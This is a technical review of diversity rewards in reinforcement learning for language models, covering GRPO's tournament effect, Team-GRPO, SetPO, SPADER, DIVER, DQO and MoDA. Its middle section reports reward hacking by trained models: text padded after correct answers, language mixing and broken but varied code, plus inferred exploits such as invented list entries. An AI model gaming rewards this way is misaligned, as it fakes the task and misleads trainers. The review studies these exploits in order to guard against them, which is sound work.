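Gao and colleagues worked out the exact size of this effect. For a rollout y, let own(y) be the reward that y itself can expect, and let ext(y) be the total reward that its K − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group. The second quantity is y's externality, the economists' term for an effect on others. On average, the update favours rollouts with a high value of

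own(y) + ω · ext(y)

The weight ω depends on how the trainer calculates the advantage:

- +1 for an update that raises the average reward of the whole group
- 0 for an update with no group baseline
- −1/(K − 1) for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation

The first value follows because making y more probable changes every reward in the group, and the group's average weights them equally. In GRPO, the advantage is proportional to y's reward minus the mean reward of the rest of its group. That mean has expected value ext(y)/(K − 1), so ext(y) enters the advantage with a minus sign. If the other rewards in the group don't depend on y, ext(y) is the same for every y and ω makes no difference.

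The identity holds for any reward that treats all groupmates alike, including bonuses based on finder counts. Gao and colleagues call the GRPO case a tournament. Each rollout effectively earns its own reward minus the average reward of the others, and these amounts sum to zero across the group, so one rollout can gain only if others lose.

### How much of the bonus survives

With two rollouts, the bonus can cancel out. Under a reward like DARLING's, quality × (1 + 2 × distance), two answers of quality 0.8 each earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if they are completely different and 0.8 if they are identical. Either way, the two rewards are equal, so both advantages are zero and training reinforces the diverse pair no more than the identical one.

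If the two answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages are ±0.1 at a distance of 0 and ±0.3 at a distance of 1. The bonus triples the push towards the better answer when the pair is most diverse, so a larger bonus speeds up the collapse onto one answer.

Larger groups keep part of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is a rollout's average distance from its groupmates, added to its quality. A rollout that is more distant by an amount d from every other gains d itself and raises each groupmate's bonus by d/(K − 1), which comes to another d in total. An update that raises the group's average counts 2d. GRPO counts d − d/(K − 1), so the surviving share is

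(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

Gao and colleagues use the group's average as the standard. A trainer might instead want to credit each rollout only for its own bonus, holding the other rollouts in the group fixed, which corresponds to ω = 0. The last column gives the share that remains when ω = 0.

| Group size K | Share of the group-level effect | Share of the rollout's own bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
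| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 6/7 |
| 16 | 7/15 | 14/15 |

GRPO therefore always keeps less than half of the group-level effect, however large the group. Measured against the rollout's own bonus, the loss is severe for very small groups and minor at the group sizes that most diversity methods use. GAPO, which penalises answers that are frequent in their group, uses 32 rollouts and keeps 15/31 of the group-level effect, or 30/31 of the rollout's own bonus.

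The trainer can restore the full group-level effect of an added distance bonus by multiplying the bonus by 3 at K = 4 or by 7/3 at K = 8. No multiplier works at K = 2, because the bonus has no effect there to scale up. Multiplying quality by distance, instead of adding a distance bonus, causes a further problem because the interaction between two rollouts is no longer symmetric. In exact calculations by Gao and colleagues with graded quality and embedding distances, GRPO with the best multiplier they tried reached 11%, 89% and 96% of the best group reward at K = 2, 4 and 8.

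### Credit for improving the group

Their remedy, Team-GRPO, changes ω to +1. It calculates the group's average reward twice, once with the rollout and once as if the rollout had never been in the group:

advantage = K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without this rollout)

Suppose four rollouts each recommend a museum. Three choose the same one, with a quality of 1, and the fourth chooses another, with a quality of 0.2. Each rollout's reward is its quality plus the share of the other three that chose a different museum. The three matching rollouts earn 1.33 each and the fourth earns 1.2, for an average of 1.3. GRPO subtracts this average, which gives the matching rollouts +0.03 and the fourth −0.10.

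Without the fourth rollout, no rollout would earn a bonus and the average would be 1.0, so Team-GRPO gives the fourth rollout +1.2. Without one of the matching rollouts, the average would be 1.4, so each matching rollout gets −0.4. The two methods push in opposite directions from the same rewards. Team-GRPO follows the reward more faithfully, even when the bonus is badly designed. Its choice is right if the reward is right, but the reward in this example favours a poor museum for being different.

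Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the bonus comes from pairwise distances, because the trainer can delete one rollout from the distance table and recalculate. If a judge model has to rate the whole set, Team-GRPO needs K more calls per group. Its estimate is also noisier, with 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of a standard group-relative method in exact calculations for groups of four or more.

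### The tournament in trained models

The identity describes the average update, so Gao and colleagues also checked where training actually ends up. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose one of four options, whose qualities were 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The model answered with a single letter, which let them read its exact probabilities. Each answer's reward was again its quality plus the share of other answers in the group that differed from it.

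| Training | Best option | Second | Third | Worthless option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| No group baseline, K = 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

With two rollouts, GRPO ended at 1.00 even with a bonus five times as large. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction, the trained probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total across the four options. This is strong evidence that the mathematics holds in a simple setting. The table also shows the drawback of a bonus with no correctness gate. Team-GRPO chose the worthless option 4% of the time, as its reward implied it should.

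The second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the reward encouraged its answers to match the real distribution. Before training, the squared error on unseen questions was 0.20. With two rollouts, GRPO raised it to 0.49 because the model nearly always gave the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight rollouts, GRPO reached 0.18 and Team-GRPO stayed at 0.08. Poly-EPO, an earlier method that scores sets of responses, did about as well as Team-GRPO with four or eight rollouts, so the advantage comes from the corrected weight and is not specific to Team-GRPO.

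In the third experiment, the model was trained on open-ended requests and then gave ten responses to each of 400 NoveltyBench test prompts. The reward was quality × (1 + 2d), where d is the average embedding distance. "Set utility" adds up the quality of the responses that add something new, with less weight on later ones. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Set utility | Distinct responses | Quality of the first response |
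|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO did better than GRPO on both measures of the set, but its first response was worse at both group sizes. A second evaluation, with another language model as the judge, found the same pattern. At K = 8 the gap in set utility was fairly small, at 2.61 for Team-GRPO and 2.35 for GRPO. Gao and colleagues regard the lower first-response quality as the tradeoff that the reward incentivizes. They are right, but someone who reads only the first response gets a worse one from Team-GRPO than from GRPO.

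The paper is a recent preprint, and it seems to have no published replies or independent replications yet. Its proof is short and easy to check. It is less certain how much the effect matters for the larger groups and more complicated rewards that search agents use.

### Adding the bonus after the comparison

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from DARLING, uses a similar kind of credit for mathematics. An embedding model measures the similarity of every pair of solutions. Each solution's average similarity to the others is x, and the group's diversity is the average of −ln(1 + x) over all solutions in the group. A solution's credit is its marginal contribution to that diversity.

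Suppose two of three solutions are identical and the third has a similarity of 0 to both. The group's diversity is −0.27. Without the third solution it would be −0.69, so the third gets a credit of +0.42. Removing one of the duplicates would raise it to 0, so each duplicate gets −0.27. SetPO multiplies these credits by a chosen weight and adds them to the GRPO advantages after GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

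SetPO adds its diversity credits after the group comparison, which would otherwise weaken them. The credits also remain even when all the rollouts are correct, a case where plain GRPO sets every advantage to zero. Gao and colleagues show that the diversity part of SetPO is a special case of Team-GRPO. The balance between diversity and correctness still varies between questions, because GRPO rescales the correctness part for each group but SetPO doesn't rescale the diversity part.

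With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding SetPO to GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%. So a bonus for varied solutions doesn't have to make a single response worse, at least in mathematics, where exploring more approaches can help the model learn a better one. Because the baselines were the same algorithms without a diversity term, these comparisons don't separate the benefit of leave-one-out credit from the benefit of having any diversity bonus.

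### What 1/N sharing pays for

When N attempts in a group find the same correct name, the rarity part of SPADER's reward gives each of them 1/N, multiplied by β. Before multiplying by β, the shares for each name found add up to 1, so the total over all names is the number of distinct correct names the group found, or its coverage.

A share of 1/N is also the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result fairly among contributors. It is the coverage a rollout adds when rollouts join the group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The first rollout to find a name adds 1 and later finders add nothing. Each of the N finders comes first in 1/N of the orders, so its average is 1/N. This share differs from what the group would lose without the rollout. If two rollouts find a name, each gets 1/2, although the group would still have the name if one of them were removed.

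The externality identity makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose each of K independent rollouts finds a particular name with probability p. A rollout that finds it can expect a share of

s = (1 − (1 − p)^K) / (Kp)

The find adds to coverage only if none of the other K − 1 rollouts makes it, so the expected added coverage is

v = (1 − p)^(K − 1)

The groupmates' total share is 1 − s if this rollout finds the name and 1 − v if it doesn't. Finding it therefore changes their total by v − s, which is negative or zero. With GRPO's weight of −1/(K − 1), the credit for the find is s + (s − v)/(K − 1), or

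(Ks − v) / (K − 1)

For 16 rollouts, this gives:

| Chance of finding the name, p | Expected share s | Added coverage v | Credit under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00003 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | almost 0 | 0.07 |

GRPO's credit is close to the expected share in every row, so with 16 rollouts the tournament hardly changes the incentive. The difference between sharing and rewarding added coverage is much larger. When half of the rollouts find a name, one more find adds almost nothing to the group's coverage but still earns 0.133. A name with a 1% chance of being found earns about seven times as much as that name under GRPO, but would earn about 28,000 times as much if the trainer rewarded added coverage.

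Different incentives can still lead to the same trained model. Gao and colleagues calculated where training would end for several rewards, using small sets of possible answers and one answer per response. The table gives the group reward under GRPO as a percentage of the reward under Team-GRPO.

| Reward | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N shares of each distinct answer | 61% | 100% | 100% |
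| Credit only for answers that no groupmate gave | 3% | 94% | 40% |
| Quality × distance | 83% | 90% | 96% |

1/N sharing did well with four or more rollouts, while the stricter rule of rewarding only unique answers did badly with eight. Training without a group baseline also reached only 40% in that case, so the poor result comes from the rule, not from GRPO's subtraction. In another calculation, for coverage with shared credit, GRPO reached 91% with both four and eight rollouts, so 1/N sharing may not always do as well as the first row suggests. None of these cases includes a model that returns a list.

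### Whether group coverage is the right target

A user normally sees one rollout, not a group of 16. An answer that every rollout finds is therefore what the user wants, even though finding it 15 more times adds nothing to the group's coverage.

Suppose a county has eight municipalities. One model always returns the same six, and another returns one chosen at random each time. In a group of 16 rollouts, the first model covers six names and the second covers about 7.1 on average. The second model scores higher on group coverage, although each of its responses gives the user one name instead of six.

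In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that diversity bonuses can rank a varied model with low rewards above a less varied one with higher rewards. They propose using several reward functions and scoring a set of responses by its best response under each. If each function accepts a different answer, all functions count equally, and each set contains at least two responses, the highest-scoring model is equally likely to give each correct answer.

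This method works well when each response contains one answer. For lists, a natural choice would be one reward function for each name in the answer key, but the score would measure how many names the group finds collectively. Once any rollout had found the county seat, including it in the others would not raise the score. The method avoids giving credit to wrong answers, but it doesn't ensure that each user gets a full list.

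Gao and colleagues defend the group total as the target because the methods they examine are judged on sets of responses, for example by whether any of several attempts is correct. That argument doesn't apply to SPADER, which Shi and colleagues judged by the precision, recall and F1 of individual responses. It would apply to a system that ran many searches and merged the results, but such a system would take more compute. In *Escaping the Mode*, an earlier version of the Multi-Answer RL paper, giving several answers in one response took fewer tokens in total than repeated sampling from a single-answer model.

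If the target is one complete list, a rarity bonus makes more sense as a temporary aid to exploration. It helps the model learn to find a township it rarely finds, and it shrinks as the model finds that township more often. Something else then has to keep the township in every list, and in SPADER the base reward α does this.

Before search costs, discounting and division by the length of the key, the total search reward across the group is α times the number of finds plus β times the number of distinct names. In the example of the eight municipalities, with SPADER's α of 1 and β of 4, the first model earns 16 × 6 + 4 × 6 = 120 and the second earns 16 + 4 × 7.1, or about 44. The base reward reverses the ranking, since with α = 0 the second model would earn about 28 and the first 24.

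This may help explain why SPADER's recall on QAMPARI fell without the base reward, though not why its recall on WebQSP rose slightly.

### How SPADER differs from the simple case

The calculations above assume one reward and one comparison per rollout. SPADER compares returns at the same step number but counts finders across whole rollouts. Suppose one rollout finds Black Creek Township in its first round of searching and another finds it in its third. The later find halves the first rollout's bonus, but that bonus belongs to step 1 and isn't part of any return at step 3. The loss doesn't change the average at step 3, so the second rollout gets no extra credit for causing it. For this pair, ω is effectively 0. If both had found the name in the third round, the loss would have counted. The tournament effect should therefore be strongest for the first search and weaker for later ones.

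SPADER also divides by the standard deviation, which the identity doesn't cover. Gao and colleagues found that this division can help or hurt. With K = 4, the division lowered the probability of the best option in the four-option experiment from 0.88 to 0.70, closer to Team-GRPO's 0.53, and raised the error on the survey questions from 0.18 to 0.21.

With 16 rollouts and a base reward that doesn't depend on the group, the tournament probably matters less for SPADER than the choice of α and β. In the simple model, where a name's credit is α plus β times its GRPO credit, a name with a 1% chance of being found gets 4.7 and a name with a 50% chance gets 1.5. Rewarding added coverage instead of giving 1/N shares would change these to 4.4 and 1.0, so common names would lose about a third of their credit. Gao and colleagues cite SPADER but didn't train a search agent, so the effect of this change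 on recall is unknown.

They also derive an estimator that sets ω to 0, which a trainer could use to remove only the tournament. It subtracts the average reward that the groupmates would have earned without the rollout. Suppose a rollout and three others out of 16 find a name, so the rollout's share is 1/4. Subtracting the 15 groupmates' actual average share, 0.05, leaves 0.20. Without the rollout, the three other finders would have had 1/3 each, so this estimator subtracts an average of 0.067, which leaves 0.183. This requires only recounting the finders, with no further searches or model calls.

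## Ways diversity bonuses are exploited, and the guards against them

A diversity bonus rewards any difference its measure detects, including differences that are no use to a reader. The exploits researchers have observed in training come from mathematics, code and open-ended writing. Those described below for lists of names are inferred from the reward formulas.

### Random text after a correct answer

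Chen and colleagues found the clearest case while training DQO, which compares the embeddings of whole responses, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. At first they scored quality only by whether the final answer was correct, and the model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In their example, the problem involves 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones. The response correctly gives a total of 110, then writes an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and begins to solve it.

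Adding unrelated text after a correct answer can raise the total reward, because the correctness reward depends only on the answer, while the diversity reward depends on an embedding of the entire response. The added text makes the response less similar to the other solutions. Suppose four rollouts give practically the same solution. Under DQO's formula, each gets a diversity credit of ln(5/4) = 0.22. If one of them adds random text that lowers its similarity to the others to 0.5, its credit rises to 0.59, and it keeps the full reward for correctness.

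DQO adds the two rewards together, so it has no correctness gate. But a gate on the final answer wouldn't have helped, because these responses would have passed it.

Chen and colleagues next tried multiplying the diversity credit by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would receive less credit. The model then padded its responses with text that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to in five days, it correctly answered 5, then made up and solved a second word problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The second problem has the same name and style as the first, so an embedding model probably scores it as similar to the prompt.

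Scoring quality with a reward model, a separate model that rates the whole response, eliminated the exploit because the irrelevant ending then lowered the quality score. This kind of guard works only if the quality score covers all the text that the diversity measure covers. Cutting off everything after the final answer before measuring diversity would take less compute, but the model could then put the padding before the answer.

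Chen and colleagues give one example of each exploit but don't say how often either occurred. They list the need for a reward model as a limitation because most training on reasoning tasks uses outcome rewards. A reward model also makes errors, which the model being trained can exploit.

### Longer responses, mixed languages and broken programs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Uniqueness-Aware RL, tested what happens when wrong answers can earn the bonus. Their method, DIVER, presented in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, trains a model on mathematics with eight rollouts per problem and measures diversity in two ways. The first, textual diversity, is 1 minus the average BLEU score between a response and each of the others. BLEU measures how many of a text's word sequences also appear in a second text. The second is the share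 of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

When the bonus went to all responses, or only to wrong ones, the responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Longer responses could earn a larger bonus because difference was measured with BLEU, which is based on shared wording. If a response copies another and adds nine times as much new text, only about a tenth of its words come from the original, so it counts as very different. A length penalty reduced the growth, but accuracy was still poor. The penalty removed one way of earning the bonus but didn't increase the reward for correct answers.

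Mixing languages is another exploit. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to answer the same prompt under six numbered roles ("You are role 3") and rewards each response for differing in meaning from the other five. Without a penalty for mixing languages, the model in some cases mixed them to earn the bonus, and quality fell. Li and colleagues had already seen language switching with a reward for low word overlap, which is easier to explain because a translation shares few words with the original. MoDA compares embeddings, which should capture meaning, but its embedding model was trained mainly on English and may place a translation far from the original.

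Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the MBPP programming tasks and rewarded only JPlag diversity, which measures how differently the programs are written. Diversity rose rapidly, and the share of programs that passed their tests collapsed. This is an extreme case because the reward didn't include correctness, but it shows that a model can score well on JPlag diversity with programs that don't work.

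Adding the correctness reward back made the same measure useful. The single-attempt success rate averaged 89.8% over five training runs with both rewards, compared with 72.3% with the correctness reward alone. Le Bronnec and colleagues also checked for padding and found that neither the responses nor their code had become much longer. This reward has no gate either, so a gate isn't always necessary. JPlag ignores comments and variable names, which prevents some of the easiest ways of making code look different.

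MoDA's test without a quality reward had a similar result. The model trained on diversity alone had the highest diversity of any version and the lowest accuracy in ordinary use. Its accuracy collapsed completely under the numbered roles.

A language-model judge may not prevent such exploits, because it can reward surface differences. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the diversity of their trained models' outputs. For GSM8K, it gave DQO 0.5 and GRPO 0.2, partly citing phrases such as step headings. For general instructions, it credited DQO with varied formatting. It gave DQO's short stories 0.8 while noting that they differed mainly in the characters' names and professions.

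These ratings don't show that the judge was wrong overall. In a small comparison with human raters, both the judge and the people found DQO more diverse on 16 of 18 prompts. The judge also wasn't used in training, so the model couldn't have learned to exploit it. But using such ratings as a reward would partly reward headings and formatting.

### What could go wrong with lists of names

Padding would not increase SPADER's rarity bonus, because the model doesn't write the passages that earn the bonus and can affect it only through its searches. Three other exploits are easier to imagine for lists of names, and SPADER blocks two of them by matching against the answer key.

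The first exploit is to list one place under two names. Suppose a trainer without an answer key counts every distinct name as a separate answer and uses SPADER's weights. If all 16 rollouts list Hazleton and one also lists "City of Hazleton", that rollout earns 1.25 for the common name and 5 for the rare one, a total of 6.25 for a single town. The model could repeat this with every town it knows.

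A model that gives two names for the same place can earn credit twice only if SPADER's answer key lists that place as two separate answers. If the key has both names under one answer, they count as one find. If it has only one of the names, the other earns nothing.

The second exploit is to invent answers. Without an answer key, a trainer might ask a language model to judge whether each name is correct. Suppose this judge wrongly accepts 5% of invented townships. An invented name that no other rollout gives earns 5 if the judge accepts it, so it earns 0.25 on average. If wrong names aren't penalized, five invented names earn as much on average as the county seat.

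SPADER blocks this exploit too, because it gives no reward for a name outside the answer key. A trainer who replaces an incomplete key with a judge may be able to reward some of the correct answers the key omits, but risks rewarding false ones.

The third exploit is to match a name used in another sense. SPADER doesn't block it, and ordinary words can cause the same problem as the several Butler Townships. Suppose the question asks for films directed by Spike Jonze, two of which are *Her* and *Adaptation*. The matching ignores capital letters, so the word "her" counts as a match for the first film, and almost any passage about a woman contains it. All 16 rollouts probably find that word and earn 1.25 each. If only one rollout retrieves a passage about adaptation in biology, and no rollout finds the film *Adaptation*, that rollout earns 5.

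A passage can also name a correct answer without giving evidence for it. For a question about films set in Rome but not shot there, a general list of films set in Rome earns the search reward for every correct title on it, even though the list doesn't show which films were shot elsewhere. Copying the whole list lowers the model's final F1 score but doesn't change the search reward.

### Paying only for correct answers

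DIVER's main guard is a correctness gate. With d for a response's diversity and b for the weight of the bonus, the reward is

- 1 + b × min(d, 0.65) if the answer is correct
- 0 if the answer is wrong

In the comparison above, this was the only version that avoided both very long responses and poor accuracy.

DIVER also outperformed the same GRPO variant without a diversity bonus. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.7% to 43.1%, and the average share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 67.6% to 70.5%.

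The gate checks only the answer, so it would let through a correct solution followed by random text, as in DQO. The bonus may also favor very short responses, because BLEU penalizes a text that is shorter than the one it is compared with, which makes the short text count as more diverse. A correct response one-third as long as the others has a diversity of at least 0.86, even if every word in it also appears in theirs. Hu and colleagues don't report either exploit with the gate in place.

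The gate's main drawback is that the bonus gives little help on hard problems, where exploration matters most. If each rollout has a 2% chance of solving a problem, no rollout succeeds in 85% of groups of eight, so none can earn a bonus. In another 14%, exactly one rollout succeeds. That rollout's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, with or without the bonus, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The bonus therefore affects training in about 1% of groups, compared with 96% for a problem that half of the rollouts solve.

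The gate also doesn't ensure that the trained model is more varied overall. After training, DIVER scored lower than the GRPO variant without a bonus on both textual diversity (0.702 compared with 0.805) and the share of unique formulas (0.48 compared with 0.58). Hu and colleagues regard some of the GRPO variant's variety as unproductive randomness, and its lower accuracy supports this view. A high diversity score is therefore weak evidence that a bonus has worked.

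For lists, the gate has to apply to each name. Suppose a trainer gives a rarity bonus to every name in a list whose F1 is at least 0.5. On a question with 13 answers, a list of eight correct names has an F1 of 0.76. Adding two invented names lowers it only to 0.70, so the list still passes and both invented names get the full bonus. SPADER avoids this by checking each name separately.

### Limiting the size of the bonus

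DIVER stops increasing the bonus once diversity reaches 0.65. With a weight b of 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.065, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The weight shrinks during training because a model should explore early and use what it has learned later.

The cap removes the incentive to make responses ever stranger, but also any extra reward for a solution that is unusual for a good reason. Responses with diversities of 0.7 and 0.95 earn the same bonus. DIVER's average diversity after training was above the cap, so many responses probably earned the maximum bonus.

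Under GRPO, a bonus with a small weight can still have a large effect on easy problems. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven have a diversity of 0.45, and the eighth reaches the cap. The seven each get a reward of 1.045, and the eighth gets 1.065. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if only the eighth rollout were correct. This rescaling may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found similar test scores across several weights.

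DQO's results show that too large a bonus can cause problems even when a reward model reads the whole response. DQO adds 1 to the diagonal of its similarity matrix, which limits the penalty for a duplicate. With four rollouts and a bonus weight of 2, if three responses are identical, a completely new fourth response earns 0.94 more than another copy. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 increases that gap to 4.24, while the quality reward has a maximum of about 1.

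On GSM8K, this change raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.54 to 0.88 but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. With the usual addition of 1, accuracy was 77.7% even at a weight of 5. That setting gives a gap of 2.35, so the bonus can be fairly large before it lowers accuracy.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Hu and colleagues also describe DIVER's bonus as potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The method assigns a number, the potential Φ, to every state that a rollout can pass through. Each step then earns the change in potential:

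extra reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

(If the task discounts later rewards, the formula discounts the new potential too.) Over a whole rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel:

total extra reward = Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

All rollouts for a question start from the same state. If they also end with the same potential, usually zero, they receive the same total extra reward, so their ranking doesn't change. A policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, a property called policy invariance. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, and Hu and colleagues base their proof on it.

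In DIVER, however, the final potential differs between rollouts because it is the diversity of the finished response. The potential of the question is zero, so the total is the diversity score. Suppose two correct solutions have diversity scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and treat these scores as fixed, as the theorem does. Without the bonus, both earn 1, so always giving the first is optimal. With a bonus weight of 0.1, they earn 1.02 and 1.06, so always giving the first is no longer optimal. The invariance that Hu and colleagues claim therefore doesn't seem to hold.

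Their proof leaves out the requirement that the potential be the same at the end of every response. It also treats diversity as a fixed property of a response, although diversity depends on the other rollouts in the group. The cap and the gate also change the bonus in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

DIVER has a weaker guarantee than full invariance. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a model that maximises the reward still answers correctly whenever it can. This guarantee comes from the gate and needs no potentials. Full invariance would defeat the purpose of the bonus, because the bonus could not make one correct solution better than another.

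True potential-based shaping would have no effect on plain GRPO, which uses only the total reward of each rollout. Shaping would change every total by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean would remove the change. It wouldn't reward discoveries in SPADER either, because a newly found name would earn a reward at once and lose it at the end. SPADER uses the return from each step onwards, and shaping would only subtract from that return the potential the rollout had already reached, which the next search can't affect. Shaping is more useful for algorithms that estimate future rewards after every step, because they can learn from the early reward.

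Even where invariance holds, it applies only to the best possible policy. It doesn't determine what a model will learn in a limited number of updates, such as the 350 in DIVER's main training run. Hu and colleagues warn that a model may neglect correctness in favor of diversity, which is much easier to achieve on a hard problem. Invariance also preserves any faults in the original reward, such as ignoring everything after the final answer.

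### A quality threshold for each prompt

Open-ended requests have no correct answer to check, so MoDA uses a reward model as its gate. Before training, the original model gives five responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The threshold for that prompt is

lowest score + c × (highest score − mean score)

where c is a constant. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and c is 0.5. The mean is 5, so the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. During training, a response can earn the diversity bonus only if it scores at least 3.5. The full reward is

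quality term + weight × gate × distance to the nearest response − penalties

The gate is 1 for responses that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest. The quality term rises with the reward model's score, so improving a response that fails the gate still raises its reward, though the term levels off well above or below the threshold. The penalties apply to excessive length, the wrong language, and faulty formatting, including a repeated role label.

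Basing the bonus on distance to the nearest response also prevents a known failure of average distance. When Chen and colleagues tested average distance, two cities came to dominate. With nearest distance, six responses that form two groups of three near-copies earn almost no bonus, however far apart the groups are, because each has a near-copy. But a single duplicate also removes the bonus of the response it copies.

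The gate stops responses that the reward model scores clearly below the original ones. A reward that added quality and diversity did worse. It increased diversity only modestly at a diversity weight of 1 and a lot at weights of 10 and 100, but at those higher weights accuracy under the numbered roles fell.

The gate's threshold also depends on how varied the original responses were, which may be a problem for lists. If all five responses receive the same score, the threshold equals that score. Suppose the original model always answers the Luzerne County question with the same seven well-known towns and scores 7 each time. If a longer list included many obscure townships that the reward model couldn't check, and it scored 6.9 as a result, it would earn no diversity bonus.

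Plausible responses that fit the request poorly can still pass. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives responses to a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, which clearly fits, but also *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are real novels, but it is doubtful that they often appear on such lists, and their similar titles suggest a rather shallow search for alternatives.

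The benchmark results are mixed in the same way. The table compares each original model with its MoDA version on NoveltyBench, where diversity is the average embedding distance between responses. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Quality before | Quality after | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 4.58 | 5.47 | 0.224 | 0.470 |
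| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 4.90 | 3.39 | 0.258 | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no thinking | 4.80 | 6.17 | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| GLM-4-9B, no thinking | 4.14 | 2.70 | 0.408 | 0.521 |

Quality rose for two models and fell by about a third for the other two, so a threshold on the training prompts doesn't guarantee good responses to new prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with thinking turned off. But those tests didn't use the numbered roles, so the gain doesn't show that the model's diverse responses are good.

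The penalties are easier to understand than the gate, but each addresses only a fault that the designers anticipated. They also discourage some useful variety. A length penalty could lower the score of a complete answer to the Luzerne question, which needs 75 names, and a language penalty could lower the score of an answer that gives a place's name in its local language.

### Multiplying quality by diversity

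The next table uses four invented responses to compare three ways of combining quality and diversity scores: multiplying them, as DARLING does; adding them; and using a gate that adds diversity only when quality is at least 0.6.

| Response | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Sum with gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and common | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Good and rare | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
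| Mediocre and rare | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Worthless and rare | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, a worthless rare response receives the same reward as a good common one. The product fixes this but gives a mediocre rare response five times the reward of the good common one. Only the gated sum ranks the good common response above both the worthless and the mediocre rare responses, and this ranking depends on where the trainer sets the threshold.

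The product limits exploration less than a strict gate does. An early attempt with a quality of 0.5 still receives more reward for being different, which may help the model develop a new approach. The drawback is that common answers earn very little.

DARLING did well in Li and colleagues' own experiments, but when *Forty Shades of Blue* used it as a baseline to train Qwen3-8B, the results depended heavily on the training prompts. On a task that asks for the title and abstract of a future scientific paper, the original model scored 4.25 for quality and 0.155 for diversity. After DARLING training on MoDA's mixture of prompts, the model scored 2.33 and 0.541. After training on ordinary chat requests, as in DARLING's original recipe, it scored 4.03 and 0.192.

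A competitor ran these comparisons, and DARLING's designers might have tuned the first version better. Still, multiplying diversity by quality didn't by itself prevent a large loss of quality. How well it works also depends on what the quality score covers. If the score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, multiplying by it only removes the reward for wrong answers, and random text after a correct answer would still raise the reward.

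## Rewards for searching, and repeated searches

SPADER rewards the model for correct names that its searches retrieve. Other training methods have rewarded simpler things, such as making a search, retrying after a failed one, or searching more often. The less a reward depends on what a search returns, the easier it is to earn with a useless search. Most of the experiments below use questions with a single answer, so they are better evidence of how rewards change searching than of how they affect coverage of a list of answers.

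### Paying for the search itself

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, add a small bonus for using the search engine. The reward for an answer is

- F1 + 0.1 if the model searched at least once and F1 is above zero
- F1 otherwise

F1 here measures the word overlap between two short answers. Only the first search earns a bonus, so the rule encourages one unnecessary search but not repeated searching. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group answer correctly from memory, but four of them search anyway. Those four receive a reward of 1.1 and the others receive 1.0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. Training then reinforces searching as strongly as it would reinforce correct answers if four rollouts were right and four were wrong.

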